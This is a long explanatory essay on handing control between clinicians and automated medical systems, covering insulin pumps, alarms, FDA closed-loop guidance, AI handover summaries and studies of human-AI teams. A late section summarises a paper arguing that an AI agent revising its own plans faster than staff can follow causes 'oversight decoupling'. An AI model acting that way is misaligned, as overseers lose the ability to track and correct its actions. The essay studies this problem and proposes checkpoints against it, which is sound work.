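Making clinicians more suspicious also has drawbacks. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced participants relied less on AI, and noted that this could lead them to ignore accurate advice. Physicians in Festor's study stopped 29% of safe recommendations. In Everett's trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly higher than physicians working with it, though the difference could be due to chance. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which language models outperformed physicians at diagnosis and choosing treatment. A clinician who freely overrules a system that is right more often than they are will make care worse.

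Most of these comparisons, however, use written cases in which the physician and the model have the same information. At the bedside, a nurse can see the patient's face, hear from the family that the patient has been vomiting, and notice that the feeding tube is disconnected. A reviewer with this kind of information can improve on a system that is better at the calculation, if the job still leaves time to go to the bedside and gather it.

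## Handing control between system and clinician

A nurse who notices a problem can take over from the insulin pump at any time. The pump may also have to give up control if it predicts that it cannot manage the patient.

*Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues, 2025) quotes the British definition of handover between people as the transfer of "professional responsibility and accountability" for some or all of a patient's care. An insulin pump has neither to transfer, since the nurse and the doctor were responsible for the patient's blood sugar all along. It can transfer only control, meaning the job of setting the next insulin rate, and the information needed to do that job.

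A handover is complete only when a particular person has accepted the job and knows enough to do it. A status display or an alarm on an infusion pump doesn't ensure this, because the nurse may not look at the display, and can silence the alarm and walk away while the pump keeps dosing. One way to check is to ask the nurse whether a person or the pump will set the next rate, then compare the answer with the mode on the pump's screen.

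Sujan and colleagues divide the design of a handover into four questions: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over, and how. Suppose the patient's infection is getting worse. The pump was giving 4 units of insulin an hour at 20:00 and has raised the rate by one unit every hour since. At 02:00 it is giving 10 units an hour, and the blood sugar is still 8.4 mmol/L. The pump will reach its upper limit of 12 units an hour at about 04:00, and after that the blood sugar will rise.

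### When to call

The pump has to alert staff early enough for somebody to take over safely. Sujan and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which drivers needed up to 8 seconds to regain full control, long enough to travel over 200 metres on a motorway. A nurse needs much longer. An hour would allow 15 minutes to finish with another patient, 15 to check the insulin line and the feed and test a blood sample, and 30 to reach a doctor who can review the patient and change the order. If the pump will probably reach its limit at 04:00 but might do so at 03:00, it should alert the nurse at 02:00, an hour before the earlier time.

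An earlier call leaves more time but rests on less evidence that the pump needs help. To find the probability at which the pump should call, suppose that a late call does 20 times as much harm as a needless one, and let p be the probability that the patient needs somebody to take over. Staying silent has an expected harm of 20p, and calling has an expected harm of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/21, so the pump should call at a probability of about 5%. This works only if the pump's probabilities are well calibrated.

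A threshold that low produces many needless calls. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pump-hours need a call, and that the pump's detector catches 90% of these and falsely flags 10% of the other 980. The nurse gets 18 useful calls and 98 needless ones, so about 16% of the calls are useful. The detector is still well worth having under the assumed weights, which count a missed hour as 20 and a needless call as 1. Its two missed hours and 98 needless calls total 138, compared with 400 if the pump never called.

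This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the nurse answers the hundredth call as promptly as the first. A stricter setting might catch 70% of the hours that need a call and falsely flag only 2% of the rest. The nurse would get 14 useful calls and about 20 needless ones, and the total cost would be 140, almost the same as before. But if staff who get 116 calls respond in time to 60% of them, and staff who get 34 respond in time to 95%, the sensitive setting leads to about 11 timely takeovers and the strict one to about 13. To choose a threshold, a hospital therefore needs to know how staff respond to different numbers of calls as well as how accurate the detector is.

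The right threshold also depends on who gets the call. If needlessly waking a doctor does four times as much harm as needlessly calling a nurse, a late call is only five times as harmful as needlessly waking the doctor, and the threshold rises to about 17%.

### Warnings in stages

The pump doesn't have to choose between a full call and silence. Sujan and colleagues suggest a "graceful handover", with trigger points that take account of both the clinical situation and how people perform. For the patient with the worsening infection, it might run like this:

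| Time | Insulin rate | Notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 7 units an hour | Silent line on the pump's screen: the rate may reach its limit before morning | The nurse checks the feed and the insulin line at the next visit |
| 02:00 | 10 units an hour | Message to the nurse's handset | The nurse comes within 15 minutes and prepares to take over |
| 02:15, if nobody has accepted | 10 units an hour | Audible alarm, and a message to the nurse in charge | Whoever is free takes over |

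The silent notice can appear while the probability is still low because it interrupts nobody. It could also make the later stages unnecessary, for instance if the nurse finds a kink in the insulin line at midnight. But nurses may learn to wait for the loudest stage, since it always comes if the problem is real. A notice that gives a specific task, such as checking the line, seems less likely to have this effect than one that only reports a rising risk.

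### Whom to call

The nurse at the bedside can check the line and the feed but may not have the authority to raise the insulin limit, and the doctor who does may be in another part of the hospital. It makes sense to call the nurse first, because what the doctor should do depends on what the nurse finds. A patient with an unrecorded feed, for example, needs a different plan from one with a worsening infection.

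When two people receive the same request at once, each may assume that the other will respond. The request should name one person, and the pump's screen should show everyone else who that person is and whether they have accepted.

Sujan and colleagues raise the possibility of a new role, an AI nurse specialist trained to manage autonomous systems. Some engineers would go further and move the supervisor out of the room. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*, published in October 2026, lists among the benefits of automated anaesthesia that one anaesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. This would not work well when two patients needed the anaesthetist at once. If each of four operations had an independent 5% chance of needing a takeover in any hour, two or more would need one within the same hour on about one eight-hour day in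 nine. Each theatre would therefore need somebody who could manage the patient until the anaesthetist arrived.

### A message from the pump

Clinicians often structure handovers with SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Sujan and colleagues asked in 2019 whether handovers between people and AI need an equivalent. Here is a draft of what the pump might send at 02:00:

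| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Situation | Insulin pump, bed 4. Blood sugar 8.4 mmol/L, in range. Insulin likely to reach its limit of 12 units an hour at about 04:00, possibly at 03:00. Blood sugar will then rise. |
| Background | Type 2 diabetes, sepsis. Insulin raised from 4 to 10 units an hour since 20:00. No change of feed and no new drugs on record. |
| Assessment | Patient responding less to insulin. Growing insulin resistance 75%, unrecorded source of glucose 20%, fault in the insulin line 5%. |
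| Recommendation | Come by 02:15. Check the line, the feed and any drugs given by hand, and test a blood sample. If all is as recorded, ask the doctor to review the patient and the limit. |

SBAR leaves out things that people can take for granted with each other. When a nurse phones a doctor, the doctor knows roughly what a nurse can see at the bedside and can assume that the nurse will keep looking after the patient in the meantime. The pump's message needs to list what the pump has no data about, because "no change of feed on record" is easy to misread as "no change of feed". It also needs to give who is setting the rate now and what will happen if nobody comes, for example that the pump will hold the rate at 12 units once it reaches the limit.

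People can also ask each other questions. I-PASS, a longer format, fits the pump better in this respect because it includes contingency planning and ends with the receiver summarising what they have heard. The pump could prompt the nurse to enter the cause they found and the rate they want. This would take longer than pressing an "accept" button, but it would give some evidence that the nurse had understood.

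The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response. When such a device leaves its automatic mode, FDA recommends that it show the reason, how to resolve the problem, the history of vital signs, and how much of the drug it has given. The draft message lacks the vital signs, which matter here because the infection may be the real emergency. It also lacks the total dose, about 42 units since 20:00.

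A nurse who rarely doses insulin may need more help choosing a rate than programming it. Sujan and colleagues cite a simulator study of 16 airline pilots whose manual control skills were mostly intact, but who had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding what to do next. The pump could therefore include a forecast for each of two or three possible rates.

### Alarms and several pumps at one bedside

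With the sensitive detector, one pump makes about 1.4 calls in a 12-hour shift. A nurse looking after two patients with four such pumps each would get about 11 calls, more than nine of them needless. The nurse would also get alarms from monitors, ventilators and feeding pumps.

In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* (King, Shambe and Abraham, 2023), 11 nurses at an American hospital discussed how AI might help when patients come out of surgery. Several said that existing alerts caused alarm fatigue and that staff would probably ignore additional ones unless they were of high value. Their expectation fits the reasoning behind the stricter setting, although they were not reacting to a working system.

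Sujan and colleagues recommend ranking alarms, as engineers do in industrial control rooms to avoid overloading operators. The ranking should reflect how soon harm would follow and how serious it would be. An alarm for an insulin pump that will reach its limit in two hours should rank below one for a noradrenaline syringe that will be empty in five minutes. No manufacturer can rank its own alarms against those of other companies' devices, so the hospital has to do it.

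Pumps can also affect each other through the patient. FDA gives the example of a device that controls blood pressure with one drug and the depth of anaesthesia with another, where each control loop can disturb the other. Something similar could happen to the patient with sepsis. As the infection worsens, blood pressure falls, and an automated noradrenaline pump raises its dose. Noradrenaline tends to raise blood sugar, so the insulin pump raises its dose too. Both pumps may then approach their limits at the same time and alert the same nurse, who would have to take over both doses during an emergency. It would be better for the nurse to get a single message about both trends, and to take over one pump while the other continues within its limits.

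### If nobody takes over

A handover can fail because everyone is busy, so the pump also needs a safe way to run on its own. FDA calls this a fallback mode, which a device enters when it detects a fault. FDA recommends that designers allow for the user's reaction time and that the fallback mode not hinder the user from taking over. In one of its examples, a device loses its sensor, notifies the user and continues giving the drug at a predetermined rate.

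Choosing that rate is difficult. Return to the simplified patient whose liver raises blood sugar by 4 mmol/L an hour and whose feed raises it by another 2, while each unit of insulin an hour lowers it by 1. The pump is giving 6 units when its sensor fails, and it can't detect whether the feed stops afterwards:

| Fixed insulin rate | If the feed continues | If the feed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units an hour | Steady | Falls by 2 mmol/L an hour |
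| 4 units an hour | Rises by 2 mmol/L an hour | Steady |
| None | Rises by 6 mmol/L an hour | Rises by 4 mmol/L an hour |

If insulin continues at the last rate and the feed stops, a blood sugar of 8 falls below 4.4 in under two hours. At the lower rate of 4 units, the worst outcome is a blood sugar of 12 after two hours, which is undesirable but much less urgent. The lower rate therefore gives staff more time, although no fixed rate is safe indefinitely.

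Sujan and colleagues report that the self-driving car company Waymo argued in 2018 for ultimately removing human drivers, because drivers cannot react quickly enough to ensure safety. Giving insulin differs from driving because a car in difficulty can often stop at the roadside, whereas a patient who needs insulin must still receive it. Somebody therefore has to be able to take over if the system fails.

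### Giving control back

By the next afternoon, the patient is recovering and the nurse wants the pump to resume. The pump has missed part of the treatment, and a gap in its data could be as dangerous as the original problem.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 10 mmol/L and the target is 7. Insulin and glucose are otherwise in balance, and each extra unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 1 mmol/L. The nurse injects 3 units by hand at 13:50 and switches the pump back to automatic at 14:00. Those 3 units are enough to bring blood sugar down to 7. A pump without a record of the injection would calculate that the patient needs 3 more units, and delivering them would lower blood sugar to about 4.

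FDA recommends that before a device resumes automatic control, it prompt the user to enter the treatment they gave. For the insulin pump, the nurse would enter every dose of insulin or glucose with its time, any change in feeding, and any drug that affects blood sugar, such as a steroid. The nurse should also enter why they took over. If the insulin line was kinked, the pump should discard the estimates of insulin sensitivity it made during that time, but if the cause was the infection, its recent estimates may still be useful.

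FDA also recommends entrance criteria, which specify the information a device must have before it starts an automatic mode. Reconnecting a sensor should therefore not be enough to restart automatic control. Otherwise the pump might start adjusting the rate while the nurse believes they are still in control, and both might respond to the same high reading. The nurse should have to start automatic control deliberately, and the screen should then show that the pump is setting the rate and when it took over.

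### Closed-loop devices in use

Unlike the pump in this example, several closed-loop devices are already in clinical use. *Artificial pancreas* (Kitagawa, Munekage and colleagues, 2025) describes the STG-55, a bedside machine from the Japanese company Nikkiso for surgical and critically ill patients. It continuously draws less than 2 mL of blood an hour and gives insulin or glucose to keep blood sugar in a set range. Wearable systems such as the MiniMed 780G and Omnipod 5 mainly serve people with type 1 diabetes. They measure glucose under the skin, where changes lag behind those in the blood by about 5 to 20 minutes, and their readings can be less accurate in critical illness. In a pilot trial with 49 surgical patients in hospital, *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* found that blood sugar was in range 76% of the time with a closed-loop system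 and 61% with a conventional pump.

In anaesthesia, GE's Et Control software adjusts the gas supply to reach targets the clinician sets for exhaled oxygen and anaesthetic gas, according to the FDA's *Et Control*. The FDA approved it in March 2022. GE HealthCare's *University of Michigan study presentation at Anesthesiology 2025* (2025) cites its use in 238 cases over six months at a Missouri hospital. A trial reported in *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* used AsisTIVA, a Nihon Kohden system that controls an intravenous sedative, painkiller and muscle relaxant.

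Hamilton Medical sells INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode that continuously adjusts breathing support and oxygen. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports ACTiVE, a randomised trial of the mode with 1,201 patients in seven intensive care units. In the first 28 days, patients on the automated mode had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator, which was not significantly different from the median of 16.3 days with conventional care.

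The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* reports that the automated mode was in use for a median of 96% of patient-hours. The other 4% is about an hour a day, so switching in and out of automatic control may be a routine part of using such a device. The trial's main results are patient outcomes, which provide little evidence of how well staff handled those switches.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial with 26 adults on dialysis in which one patient had severe hypoglycemia while assigned to a closed-loop insulin system. The algorithm was not operating at the time, which suggests that its dosing was not directly at fault. The system as a whole could still have contributed, because using it includes periods when the algorithm isn't operating. A single case can't show whether such periods are especially risky.

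The other report, a 2025 FDA recall record, describes a circuit-board defect in some Hamilton-C6 ventilators that could interrupt ventilation during use. The defect was not specific to automated ventilation, but it shows the limit of gradual handovers. A device that fails without warning cannot alert staff in stages, so they have to notice the failure at once and know how to support the patient without it.

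### What the FDA guidance asks of manufacturers

FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices treats loss of situational awareness as a hazard that manufacturers should plan for. It defines this loss as "reduction of the user's awareness of the patient or technology state" due to automation. It also names complacency, automation bias and skill degradation as hazards.

To keep a device from hiding a patient's decline, FDA recommends that it display past as well as current doses and indicate when it is near its limits, for instance when it has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected. FDA also suggests that trainees may need to experience in simulation both automation failures and their own loss of awareness. If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that the user's intervention is an adequate safeguard.

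That last recommendation is the most valuable, because manufacturers who follow it must test what they would otherwise assume about nurses. But the guidance is not binding, and it leaves manufacturers to work out how long a safe takeover may take. It also gives little specific advice on machine learning, and encourages companies to discuss designs that use it with the agency. These would include a pump that learns a protocol for each patient.

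### AI-written summaries at the change of shift

When the night nurse goes home, the day nurse takes over supervising the insulin pump and caring for the patient. If the pump sends an alert during the change of shift, each nurse may think it is for the other. The pump could avoid some of these alerts by showing its early warnings shortly before the shift changes, while the night nurse is still there to explain what happened.

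AI could also write the summary that the day nurse reads, but there is little evidence yet of how well this works in practice. Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, published up to January 2024, of technology for handovers between hospital staff. Most of the tools were simple, such as electronic checklists, and 33 of the studies were at the pilot stage. None reported a successful clinical implementation of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nurse Handover*, an editorial by Singh, Ahmed and Nashwan (November 2026), still describes most applications as concepts or pilots, with limited evidence that they reduce errors or save time. It recommends measuring error rates and completeness in pilot tests but gives no figures for either.

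A summary can be wrong in what it includes or in what it leaves out. It might include "tube feed running", taken from an order, when the feed has been off since midnight. A nurse can catch this by looking at the feeding pump. An omission is harder to catch because nothing in the text prompts a check. "Blood sugar stable overnight" is true of the patient with the worsening infection, but it omits that the insulin rate more than doubled.

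Many summaries can be incomplete even when a system rarely omits any given fact. If a summary should contain 20 facts and the system includes each of them 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one summary in three will lack at least one. How much this matters depends on which facts are missing, so a hospital should count the dangerous omissions separately.

Checking summaries against the patient's record would miss some of these because the record is often incomplete, as the nurses in King and colleagues' study noted. A fairer test would be to have the outgoing nurse list the most important facts before seeing the summary, then compare the two.

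Nearly all the nurses King and colleagues interviewed thought that if AI identified a high risk of a complication, staff would prioritise that topic at handover. This may be a better use of AI than replacing the conversation, because the outgoing nurse can add what nobody recorded. King and colleagues also cite research in which earlier electronic summaries were too rigid and incomplete to be useful, and interfered with the notes incoming nurses took to help them absorb the information. A hospital that introduces AI summaries could therefore keep the spoken handover and have the incoming nurse summarise the plan in their own words, including what they will do if the pump reaches its limit.

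## Keeping a common picture across a whole team

A spoken handover can give two nurses the same understanding of the insulin pump. But a patient in intensive care also has doctors, a pharmacist and several other devices, and each has information that someone else will need. Nobody can learn all of it, so team members have to know which person or device to check for the information they need.

### Who knows what

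In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" for a team's knowledge of who knows what. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, describe three processes behind it. Team members learn what each teammate knows (encoding), remember it (storage), and use it to get information from the right person (retrieval).

Transactive memory reduces how much information a team has to share. A pharmacist reviewing the patient's drugs doesn't need to follow the insulin rate all night, but does need to know that the pump records it, because the record can reveal a worsening infection. A pharmacist who thinks the pump only delivers insulin will not check the record.

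Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, warn that a team may never learn information held by an AI system if nobody knows to ask for it. They add that the team's directory must cover when to trust the system. A useful entry for the pump would be that it is a good source on the patient's response to insulin but has no information about feeding.

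The AI system may not have a record of what each person on the team knows. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 office and knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI. The workers knew roughly what the AI was good at, but the AI lost whatever it had learned about their expertise when they opened a new chat. Human colleagues, by contrast, went to them when they needed that expertise. The sample was small and did not focus on clinicians. An assistant that keeps a memory between conversations would avoid part of the problem.

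AI may also leave team members knowing less about each other. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software developers, starts from the theory that colleagues keep track of who knows what by consulting one another, so they may lose track if they ask an AI instead. Something similar could happen on a ward. If a junior doctor asks a chatbot how steroids affect insulin, the doctor doesn't find out that the night pharmacist is an expert on the subject, and the pharmacist doesn't find out that this patient is on steroids.

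### A screen that only one person sees

Suppose a doctor describes a patient's falling blood pressure to an AI system on a phone, reads in the reply that the adrenal glands may be failing, and orders a steroid. The nurse sees the order but not the reasoning, so the nurse doesn't know what effect the doctor hopes to see or when to report that it hasn't happened. The doctor and nurse now understand the patient's condition differently, and only the doctor has the information to discover this.

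The developers of CONCERN avoided this by putting its score in a patient list that nurses and doctors already used. Physicians who helped design a display for treating injured children also wanted the whole team to see it, so that everyone would work from the same understanding (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*).

The researchers then tested the display on 35 clinicians, who had about two minutes to decide on treatment in each of 12 simulated cases. They made the right decision more often with the AI's information and recommendations than with no AI, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The information alone made no significant difference. Some participants feared that recommendations would cause conflict and distrust within a team. Each participant worked alone, so the experiment could not test this or whether a shared display unites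 a team.

A shared screen can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. Suppose a nurse and a doctor would each miss a wrong recommendation 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both miss it 9% of the time. If the same display misleads them both, that figure could approach 30%. It would help to show everyone the patient's data first, and the recommendation only after they have said what they think.

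### Intensive care teams and a self-adjusting ventilator

*Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness* (2023), by Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, is an early study of transactive memory in clinical teams that included an AI system. The researchers observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses from a Swiss teaching hospital, randomly assigned to 45 teams of four, during their yearly simulation training. Each team treated a mannequin with one of three conditions: a heart attack with a disturbed heart rhythm, multiple injuries with air trapped around a lung, or septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that continuously adjusts itself to the patient. All participants had worked with it for at least six months.

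A trained observer marked 9,850 instances of five behaviours in the recordings: asking a colleague for information, consulting the ventilator, reading other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up to voice a doubt or contradict someone. Two senior physicians scored each team's treatment against a checklist. The researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing ones.

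The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they performed any of the five behaviours, so the more useful comparison is the order in which they performed them. Lag sequential analysis counts how often one behaviour comes directly after another and compares that count with the number expected by chance. A z-value above 1.96 means the second behaviour followed the first significantly more often than expected by chance, and a value below −1.96 means it did so significantly less often.

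| First behaviour | Next behaviour | z, higher-performing teams | z, lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people raised a new idea or an objection after looking at the ventilator more often than chance would predict. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt based on a machine's information, because they have less to fear socially. They also warn that staff could come to hide behind the technology and leave their own, equally valid doubts unspoken.

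The paper prints p = 0.012 beside the z-value of 1.55, which would make that link significant in the lower-performing teams as well. The correct two-sided value is 0.12, so the printed figure probably has a misplaced zero. Several other printed p-values are also wrong, matching the height of the normal curve at z instead of the area in its tails, so the z-values are more reliable.

The z-values support a difference between the groups much better for speaking up than for new hypotheses. A link that is significant in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. If both groups had similar numbers of events, a rough test is to divide the difference between their z-values by the square root of 2. This gives 3.0 for speaking up, which is significant, and 1.0 for new hypotheses, which is not. Both figures are probably too high, because the method treats the events as independent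 although they came from just 45 teams.

The study was observational, so the direction of cause is unclear. Good teams may have looked at the ventilator because they already suspected something. The scenario could also matter, because a ventilator gives more useful information when air is trapped around a lung than during a heart attack. If teams with the lung case also tended to score higher, that alone could produce the pattern. The negative values for colleagues don't show that conversation suppresses ideas. One question often leads to another, and if questions follow each other more often than chance, there is less room for anything else to follow them.

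The term "AI agent" overstates what this ventilator did. It did not suggest diagnoses or address anyone, and staff consulted it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns. A good display of the same lung data might have worked as well without any self-adjustment. The researchers compared the ventilator with colleagues, not with an ordinary monitor, so their results can't separate the effect of the self-adjustment from that of the display.

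### A chatbot in a diabetic emergency

*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that depended on the team for its data, whereas the ventilator took its own measurements. The emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood and the team has to keep adjusting fluids, insulin and potassium. Twelve experienced specialists in childhood diabetes each led a simulated case, with advice from a chatbot built on GPT-4 and supplied with current guidelines and calculation tools. The AI did not lead the treatment, although in the paper's subtitle AI is described as "not ready to lead" it.

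The specialists rated the chatbot on a scale from −3 to +3, on which scores below −0.8 count as negative. It scored 1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency (95% confidence interval −1.6 to −0.8), −1.1 for dependability and −1.05 for clarity.

In debriefings, they said they had been overloaded because the chatbot needed precise, time-stamped data and gave long recommendations that took little account of the particular child. They therefore had to sort through the chatbot's suggestions and check its results just when the team had the least attention to spare. Monzani and colleagues observe that a team able to collect, verify and enter all those data as events unfold could probably manage the emergency without the chatbot.

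The chatbot also could not tell whether a reading was false. Monzani and colleagues mention a potassium result distorted by damaged blood cells in the sample. They describe the result as misleadingly low, but damaged cells release potassium and normally make it too high. Insulin lowers potassium, so a falsely reassuring result could hide a dangerous shortage. Someone who saw that the blood was difficult to draw might suspect the sample, but the chatbot received only the number.

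This is modest evidence of overload. No team worked without the chatbot, the questionnaire measures users' experience of a product, not their workload, and the paper doesn't report how well the teams treated the child. The participants also belonged to the group working on Italy's guidelines for this emergency, so they needed the chatbot's knowledge less than most clinicians would. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might give shorter and better advice. Someone would still have to enter the data unless the hospital connected the model to the monitors and the laboratory.

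The result fits a wider pattern. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that adding an AI teammate does not automatically improve outcomes, because a team's shared understanding depends on how its members interact, not only on how capable they are.

### From the emergency call to the hospital

Everyone in these simulations was in one room, but the team changes several times before a patient reaches intensive care, and information can be lost at each change. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States for *From 911 to Hospital* and divided their work into ten stages.

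A patient like the one with the insulin pump is at home, a day earlier, when his daughter calls 911. She says that he has been coughing for a week, is now confused, and injected his long-acting insulin this morning but has not eaten. The patient is invented, but the clinicians described the kinds of losses shown in the right-hand column.

| Stage | What happens | Where the picture is lost |
|---|---|---|
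| 1. Call from dispatch | The radio message is "unresponsive", and the written notes add "seizure" | Frightened callers give wrong or incomplete details, and dispatchers fit them into broad categories |
| 2. Drive to the scene | The crew looks up the protocol for seizures | The radio is hard to hear, and it conflicts with the notes |
| 3–4. Arrival and first contact | Firefighters who got there first give a short report | The story passes through another service with its own procedures |
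| 5–6. Assessment and treatment | One partner treats the patient while the other talks to the daughter | Only one partner hears about the insulin, and stress narrows both partners' attention |
| 7–8. Departure and drive to hospital | The crew continues treatment and radios ahead | Much of the story exists only in the crew's working memory, and the connection may fail |
| 9. At the hospital | The partner who gave the treatment reports to a nurse | Staff may not listen, or the report may not convey how ill the patient is |
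| 10. Afterwards | The crew completes its records | Some details never reach the record, and any lessons stay with the crew |

Nineteen of the 25 clinicians had learned to expect this kind of distortion, which they compared to the game of telephone. One clinician had answered a call for abdominal pain several times only to find the patient in cardiac arrest.

In this example, the daughter mentioned the insulin injection in the first minute, but that information never reached the hospital. The injection can keep working for about a day. When the intensive care unit starts the insulin pump, the patient's blood sugar will respond to two sources of insulin, but the pump has data on only one. It will estimate that the patient is unusually sensitive to insulin, and that estimate will become inaccurate as the injection wears off.

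Transactive memory could have kept the fact from being lost at stage 9. The partner who had talked to the daughter knew about the injection, and the other partner knew who had talked to her. When the nurse asked about medicines, the partner giving the report only needed to pass the question to the one who had talked to the daughter.

Several clinicians wanted AI to transcribe speech during the response. A transcript of the 911 call would preserve the daughter's words, but somebody at the hospital would still have to find the line about insulin. Hou and colleagues recommend showing the whole team the same information, such as a trend of the patient's vital signs, rather than sending separate alerts to individuals. They also advise keeping the radio, phone and vehicle computer alongside any AI, so that one failure does not cut everybody off.

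These proposals come from interviews rather than observation of crews at work, and they mostly concern hypothetical systems. The researchers asked interviewees to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate, but 15 of the 25 still worried that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. One who knew of AI in dispatch said it ended up asking only a few basic questions.

### When several AI agents share the work

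Giving everyone their own AI agent might not bring the scattered facts together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic that receives calls from urgent patients. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who loses it. In one arrangement, a single agent took every call. In another, each caller had a separate agent, and these 17 to 52 agents could message one another and read shared notes.

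When each patient's facts arrived in one call, separate agents running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the single agent's 96.8%. When the facts were scattered over two to five calls, the separate agents' success rate was only 56.9%, compared with 92.6% for the single agent. All five models did worse as separate agents than as a single agent when the facts were scattered, though the gap varied.

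Claude Opus 5's agents failed to book some of the patients with scattered facts in time, and missing information does not fully explain these failures. In 80% of them, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted. Often that agent had booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

The researchers closed the gap with clearer instructions, which told every agent to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on information that arrived through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all the scenarios, Opus 5's separate agents improved from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent scored 84.3% without those instructions, so the results do not show that separate agents are better.

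No clinicians took part, so the experiment can't show how a hospital team would behave. But it shows that a team can have every fact it needs, even in one place, and still fail because no member treats acting on them as its job. For the patient from the emergency call, a hospital could make one named person responsible for asking about recent insulin and entering the answer before the pump starts.

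### AI that revises its own plans

When someone on a team notices a gap in the common picture, the others normally correct their view, and repeated corrections bring the pictures together. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this can fail when one member is an AI agent that plans and revises its own actions. They say correction works only if what people need to track is limited and stable enough for the corrections to catch up.

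They describe three kinds of uncertainty that may prevent this. A hypothetical agent that prepares the patient for a procedure illustrates them. It can book tests, move feeding times and change the insulin pump's target.

- **Trajectory uncertainty** is uncertainty about what the agent will do as its plan unfolds. At noon the nurse agrees to a plan that stops the feed at two. The procedure then moves to a later time, and by one o'clock the agent has rescheduled the feed and a blood test and changed the pump's target. The nurse is still working from the noon plan.
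- **Epistemic uncertainty** is uncertainty about whether the agent's output is well founded. The agent writes that the patient "tolerated the feed well overnight". This reads like an observation, but the agent inferred it from the absence of any note about vomiting.
- **Regime uncertainty** is uncertainty about whether the agent still has the same goals, limits and abilities. An update on Tuesday makes it more cautious about low blood sugar. The nurses' mental model, which was right on Monday, is now out of date, although the screen looks the same.

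Lou and colleagues give several reasons why repeated updating might not help. The agent can revise its plan faster than people can follow. Its early steps limit the later ones, and each step may look sensible given the one before, so nobody objects as the plan drifts. People's feedback depends partly on what the agent has already told them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is right. And when the agent's priorities change, earlier corrections may no longer apply. Staff can then agree with the agent about the patient's present state while losing track of how it makes decisions, which Lou and colleagues call oversight decoupling.

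Updating can fail in the way that Lou and colleagues describe, but only if checks reveal too few of the differences between the nurse's picture and the agent's plan to keep up with the rate at which they arise and multiply. Suppose the agent makes two changes an hour that the nurse doesn't know about. If an hourly check reveals half of all the differences, the number left after each check settles at two. If it reveals only a fifth, the number settles at eight. But if each undetected difference also leads to another before the next check, because later steps build on earlier ones, then the differences double every hour while the check removes only a fifth, and their number grows without limit.

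The strongest reply is that human colleagues also create all three kinds of uncertainty. A surgeon changes the plan during an operation, a tired doctor writes a plausible note with little to support it, and a new consultant arrives with different priorities. Teams cope by talking and checking. A hospital can also impose restrictions on an agent that it couldn't impose on a consultant. It can require approval before any step that is hard to undo, keep the same software version until staff have learned about the next one, and make the agent list everything it has changed since the nurse last looked. Lou and colleagues themselves recommend checkpoints at which people can pause the agent or take back authority.

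This reply works for the insulin pump, which controls one drug within fixed limits. Regime uncertainty is also smaller for devices whose software does not change. Bienefeld and colleagues noted in 2023 that makers of AI certified as a medical device usually froze its algorithms before clinical use.

The reply is less convincing for an agent with many tools. Lou and colleagues point out that shared norms and accountability constrain a human colleague in ways that don't apply to an agent. An agent can also make more changes in an hour than any human colleague, and a nurse who has to approve 40 mostly routine steps in a shift may stop reading them. The paper is a conceptual argument without data, so how often this happens is unknown. It also covers only one person and one AI. In a larger team, a doctor may not know about a change that a nurse approved, so the gap can differ from person to person.

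### When the plan stays the same and the situation changes

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (November 2026), agree with Lou and colleagues that a team can't establish a common picture once and rely on it afterwards. But while Lou and colleagues worry about an agent that changes, Lindley and colleagues trace much of the trouble to goals and plans that stay the same in the record while the work changes.

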